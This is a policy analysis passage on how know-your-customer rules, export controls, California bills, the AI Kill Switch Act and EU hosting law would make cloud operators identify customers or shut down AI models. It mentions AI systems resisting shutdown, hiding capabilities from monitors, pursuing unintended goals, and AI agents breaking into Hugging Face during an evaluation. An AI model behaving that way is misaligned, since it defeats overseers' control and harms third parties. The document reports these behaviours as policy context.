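Laws and proposals mostly ask operators for things they can do, because the duties lawmakers have proposed for them mainly concern who a customer is and how much computing it rents. Operators can answer both questions reasonably well from their records. Some proposals also ask operators to judge what a customer intends or what its model will be able to do, which they cannot tell from those records. Most proposals that would require someone to stop a model put that duty on developers.

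| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 | What an operator might not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud rule (proposed January 2024) | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Verify foreign customers; report some large training runs | Proposal; its AI reporting lost its legal basis in 2025 | What the finished model will be able to do |
| Remote Access Security Act | Companies that give foreigners remote access to controlled chips, once the Commerce Department writes rules | Possibly a license | Passed the House in January 2026; sent to the Senate | The customer's real identity, location and purpose |
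| California SB 1047 | Developers and operators of large computing clusters | For operators: identify customers, assess their plans, be able to shut them down | Vetoed in September 2024 | Whether the customer is telling the truth |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | File safety documents; report serious incidents | In force | No duty on operators as such |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies that run a covered model and sell access to it | Be able to stop the model; obey federal orders | House bill, introduced July 2026 | Who a business customer's users are |
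| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies that sell advanced models | Build in a kill switch | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 | No duty on operators as such |
| California's November recommendations | AI developers | Have verified shutdown plans; obey state orders | Recommendations only | No duty on operators as such |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosting companies, including cloud providers | Act on illegal activity they know about, or risk liability | In force | Anything nobody has told them |

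### Know-your-customer rules

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out AI computing power follow know-your-customer (KYC) rules like those for banks. The US government would set a threshold high enough to leave out nearly everyone except the developers of the most advanced models. Operators would verify the identities of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because an operator can suspend a customer's access at any time, while a government can't easily take back a chip once a foreign buyer has it.

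Operators already hold most of the information they would need to verify their customers. Verification is weakest against customers who lie. A shell company may have genuine papers, and a reseller may tell the operator nothing about its own customers. Still, verification would make it harder for a tenant to return under a new name after being cut off, and would give the operator someone to call before switching anything off.

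The threshold is harder to set. If KYC applied only to tenants with at least 1,000 GPUs, students and small clinics would not have to prove their identity, which would address much of the privacy objection. But a trained model with 70 billion weights can run on two H100s, so a criminal using such a model to break into a company's network would also be exempt. If the threshold were two GPUs, operators would have to check the identity documents of very many ordinary customers to find a few criminals, who have the most reason to forge theirs. KYC is therefore better suited to overseeing large training runs than to finding a small harmful service.

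In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help in malicious hacking.

Providers could have managed the identity checks, although they would have had to check every customer to find out which were foreign. The AI reports would have been harder to produce. An operator might see a foreign tenant using 20,000 GPUs for something that looks like training, but it can't tell from power readings whether the finished model will be good at hacking. It would have had to ask the tenant, or report every large run and let the government decide.

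The customer checks were based on a January 2021 executive order, and the AI reports were based on the 2023 order. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

### Renting chips to foreigners

Export controls stop some foreign companies from buying advanced US chips, but generally not from renting the same chips over the internet, because the Commerce Department's export-control bureau does not treat cloud services as exports (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the bureau require licenses for remote access and penalize violations.

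Representative Mike Lawler brought the bill to the House floor under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and went to the Senate Banking Committee, the law firm Latham & Watkins reported. It had not become law by June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

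A Congressional Research Service summary, reproduced by Congress Docket, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item over a network from a different location than the item. To apply that definition, an operator would have to determine a customer's nationality and location, and would face the same problem of false identities as under KYC. A license requirement would give some customers a stronger reason to lie.

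The law's demands on operators would depend on the rules the bureau wrote. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, controls would require a finding that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. If the bureau then required a license for all access to a certain chip by companies from a certain country, an operator could comply using its customer records. If it allowed inference but prohibited training, the operator would need to classify workloads. If it prohibited only military uses, the operator would have to rely largely on what the customer told it.

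The government could also order a stop by withdrawing the license, leaving the operator to close the account. That could work against a known foreign tenant, but the bill would give the government no similar power over an American one.

Chip-security proposals would regulate chips rather than operators. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. That could help the government find smuggled chips, but not harmful models.

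### California's first attempt

California nearly imposed duties on operators in 2024. A draft of SB 1047 on the legislation-tracking site LegiPlex required anyone operating a large computing cluster to have written procedures for when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. One procedure had to assess whether a prospective customer intended to use the cluster to deploy such a model. The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. The version that the legislature passed required operators, too, to be able to promptly shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models.

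That last duty was realistic because it concerned resources, which an operator can identify from its own records without having to recognize a model. Assessing a customer's intentions was less realistic, because an honest customer may change its plans after the lease begins, and a dishonest one can describe a forbidden project as a chatbot.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*). He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. He did not reject it on the grounds that operators would be unable to comply.

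Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 in 2025, and it took effect in 2026. According to the text on LegiScan's *CA SB53* page, it regulates "frontier developers" and how they manage catastrophic risk. Renting machines to a frontier developer does not make a cloud provider one, though a provider that trains its own advanced models may be covered.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the most detailed shutdown bill on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets all three of these conditions:

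- it operates such a system, or a larger system that incorporates one;
- it makes the technology available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The table applies these conditions to different kinds of company.

| Company | Operates the model? | Offers it to others? | Earns $500 million from it? | Covered? |
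|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer selling access to its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managed model service | Yes | Yes | Depends on its sales | Yes, if they are large enough |
| Cloud provider renting out machines | No, the tenant does | No | Its revenue comes from machines | Probably not |
| Colocation landlord | No | No | Its revenue comes from space and power | No |
| Business using a licensed model for its own work | Yes | No, if it sells only the results | Perhaps | No |

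So a managed model service could be covered, but a company that rents out raw computing power probably would not be. To be covered, a company must make the AI technology itself available, and the revenue must come from that technology. These requirements weaken the argument that a cloud platform "incorporates" its tenants' models and that renting out virtual machines is a hosted service. The sponsors also describe their target as "developers of the most powerful AI systems" in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

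Another reason it is unclear whether the bill covers managed services is that it does not specify whether revenue from several models counts together. A service that earned $100 million from each of ten models might be covered if regulators added the figures up, and exempt if they considered each model separately.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account the burden on small businesses and how companies release their weights. A later rule might therefore try to cover large cloud providers.

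The $100 million threshold also shows why operators would be difficult to include. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the threshold is 50 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 H100s running for about 208 days. At 40% utilization, that comes to roughly 7.1 × 10^25 operations. An operator that hosted the entire training run could work this out from its bills, but not how much of the computing went into the final model. An operator that hosts only the finished model has no record of the training, which may have happened on another company's machines years earlier.

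### What a covered company would have to do

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut the system down. It would also have to be able to suspend an account, user or "use pattern" that it or the Secretary had identified as risky. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving an essential service to a backup system.

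A managed-service operator can already withdraw a model or close an account, but it may be unable to single out one user behind a business customer's shared account. To suspend a pattern of use, it would have to search customers' prompts. If it has promised a customer not to search them, a duty to suspend such patterns could force it to change the contract.

Developers could face a bigger problem with copies they don't control, such as the military's copy of Claude, which Anthropic cannot shut down. The bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or noncommercial use, but has no exemption for military customers. Unless the Secretary created one for them, the Department of Homeland Security might have to require the shutdown switch that the Pentagon considered a threat.

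In the Brown University report's hypothetical attack, the bill would cover almost nobody who could stop the model. The hacking company isn't covered because it runs a licensed model only for its own business. Its colocation landlord isn't covered either. The bill might cover the original developer, but the license gives the developer no control over the copy. Regulators could try to close this gap by barring developers from licensing weights unless they keep a way to shut the model down. That wouldn't help with stolen or published weights, for which an operator may be the only company able to intervene.

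The power to order a shutdown is also narrower than some supporters suggest. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
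- unintended behavior that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the company running the system intended.

Each must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning tests designed to find a system's flaws. The sponsors present the bill as a response to the June recall of Fable 5 and the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether either would qualify. Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable while testing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, although a court might reasonably decide that an attack on another company's servers fell outside the test.

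After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and telemetry, warn affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. A cloud provider could help with verification without knowing anything about the model, because its records would show whether the developer's machines had stopped.

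According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill had not passed by late November. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, hoped to get it passed during the "lame duck" session, before the next Congress takes office.

### Who should be able to order a stop

Republican Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. The model's developer would decide when to use the switch and be responsible for using it. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Republican Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

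Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Paul's concern partly applies even to Lieu's narrower bill, because a medical software company could meet all three conditions if it built a covered model into its product, sold access to hospitals and earned $500 million from it. Lieu's bill addresses this danger by requiring the Secretary to consider backup systems and possible disruption to critical infrastructure, but backup systems help only the hospitals that have working ones.

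Leaving the switch with the company prevents a government from misusing it, but also leaves the decision with the party that loses the most revenue from a shutdown. Lieu's bill lets the government overrule the company, at the risk that officials will act on poor evidence or for political reasons.

California is considering a combination of the two. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* of September 18, 2026, gave a state agency until November 16 to advise him on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of several changes to the law. One was a kill switch for the most advanced models, which an independent organization would keep testing. Newsom had vetoed tougher rules two years earlier, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

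On November 18, California published recommendations that would require companies to develop independently verified plans for containing risks and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This power would apply when companies refused to contain a system themselves (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Developers would also have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.

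An operator could help verify such a shutdown plan by confirming that the machines in a drill had stopped. It could do less to verify another recommendation, that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The operator could check how much computing power a developer rented in total, but telemetry would not show which jobs were for designing a new model and which were for answering customers' questions.

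These are proposals for legislation, and California's legislators can introduce new bills from December 7. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". However, in September US senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress replaced state rules with a federal one, it would also decide whether a governor could order a shutdown when the federal government would not.

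Congress seemed unlikely to settle the matter quickly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the AI bills then under discussion to advance. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance of action before the November elections as essentially gone.

Other federal measures don't require operators to shut down models either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as frontier models because of their hacking abilities, and invites developers to submit those models for testing. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a package of bills from Senator Mark Warner that does address data centers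 directly, with a new tax and disclosure rules. Depending on the final rules, disclosure could help officials learn before an emergency who runs a site.

### European hosting law

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a company that stores customers' information is generally not liable for illegal activity by those customers that it does not know about. Once it knows, it must act promptly to keep that protection. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor customers or to search for illegal activity.

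This suits an operator that cannot inspect its tenants' workloads, because it doesn't have to find a harmful model itself. A victim's report of an attack may give it enough to act on if the report includes a network address and a time, but a vague warning that some tenant is running a dangerous model would not. The Act also requires hosting companies to tell the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, which could include an attack on a hospital.

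But the law gives an operator little incentive to look for harmful models, since knowing about them may increase its liability. It also works slowly if victims don't know whose model is attacking them, as Hugging Face didn't at first, because they can't tell which operator to notify.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The provider is the company that develops the model or markets it under its own name, so a cloud company doesn't become one simply by renting out the hardware. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, applies to cloud and data-center companies, but it mainly covers the security of their own services, so an operator could comply fully while a tenant's model attacked someone else.

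### Can the government make an operator look inside?

In the United States, constitutional protection depends on what information the government wants. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that bank customers could not use it to keep the bank's records of their accounts from investigators. An operator's billing records are similar to those bank records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), however, the court required a warrant for extensive records of a cell phone's location, even though the phone company already held them, because they revealed so much about a person's life.

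Telemetry could fall on either side of that line. A monthly total of GPU-hours resembles a bank statement, but very detailed power measurements may reveal a model's design or even users' text, so a court might treat them more like the location records in *Carpenter*. Regulators would have a stronger legal position if they asked only for totals and workload types.

A KYC law that gave officials unlimited access to operators' customer records could be challenged for violating the operators' own rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied. Lawmakers could largely avoid this problem by allowing a quick review before an operator had to hand over its records.

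A warrant for the contents of a confidential machine accomplishes little if the operator has no key. Congress addressed a similar problem with telephones in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994. The act requires carriers to make wiretaps possible, but they must decrypt a customer's messages only if they supplied the encryption and have the information needed to undo it. A similar rule for operators would let them offer confidential computing, and investigators would go to the tenant for the contents. If the tenant is a company, it usually can't refuse to produce its records by invoking the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination, because that protection belongs to individuals.

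The government could go further and order operators or chip makers to build in a way around the encryption. It tried something similar in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to help unlock an iPhone. Apple argued that the order exceeded the government's legal authority and that forcing it to write code was unconstitutional compelled speech. The government dropped the case after getting into the phone with outside help, which left the constitutional question open. Thieves could also try to use a way around the encryption to copy a developer's weights.

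Stopping a workload avoids most of these problems because the operator doesn't have to read its contents. An order could identify an account, a group of machines or a network address and require the operator to disconnect it. Officials would still need evidence that they had chosen the right target, but they could get it from the victim or the developer.

### Abuse of shutdown powers and lost customers

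A government that can switch off an AI system quickly can also use that power against a company it dislikes. The concern is plausible, given how the government treated Anthropic during their dispute over military use. Under Lieu's bill, an official could use the broad definition of a loss of control as a pretext. An AI system that altered one of its safety restrictions without permission might meet that definition even if it had harmed nobody.

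The bill limits this power. An order must be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then report to Congress. The company can petition for reconsideration within 48 hours and ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days.

These protections would do little in the first week. The petition does not suspend the order, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition counts as refused. A company that waited the full 48 hours to file could have its model offline for a week before the department's own review ended. If it kept the model running, it would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. For a company that earned $500 million a year from the model, that is nearly 15 times the model's average daily revenue. Few companies would take that risk, even if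 they believed the order was unlawful.

Supporters can reply that a shutdown power is of little use if the company can delay it with an appeal. US law already accepts this argument for physical dangers. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining operations before a hearing, partly because the owners could get a prompt review afterward. The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can usually see that a mine is unsafe, while a finding that an AI system is out of control may depend on a disputed interpretation of what it was trying to do. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of abuse by making each order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it. Officials could still stop an attack immediately, but they would have to defend their evidence before a long shutdown.

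Shutdown powers may also drive foreign customers away from American operators. After the June recall of Fable 5, a foreign hospital or bank could reasonably decide not to depend on a model or cloud that the U.S. government can switch off. License requirements for remote access would give foreign customers another reason to choose other providers. Latham & Watkins advised cloud providers and their users to prepare by working out how the proposed law would affect them.

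How many customers would leave depends on whether they could find comparable chips elsewhere, which is difficult while AI computing is scarce. Rules that applied only to a small group of customers would cause less alarm than a general power over all of them. Egan and Heim wanted other countries to adopt compatible KYC rules to make the rules harder to avoid. Without such cooperation, the customers most likely to leave would include those the rules were meant to catch, and US operators would have no records of them and no way to shut off their computing.
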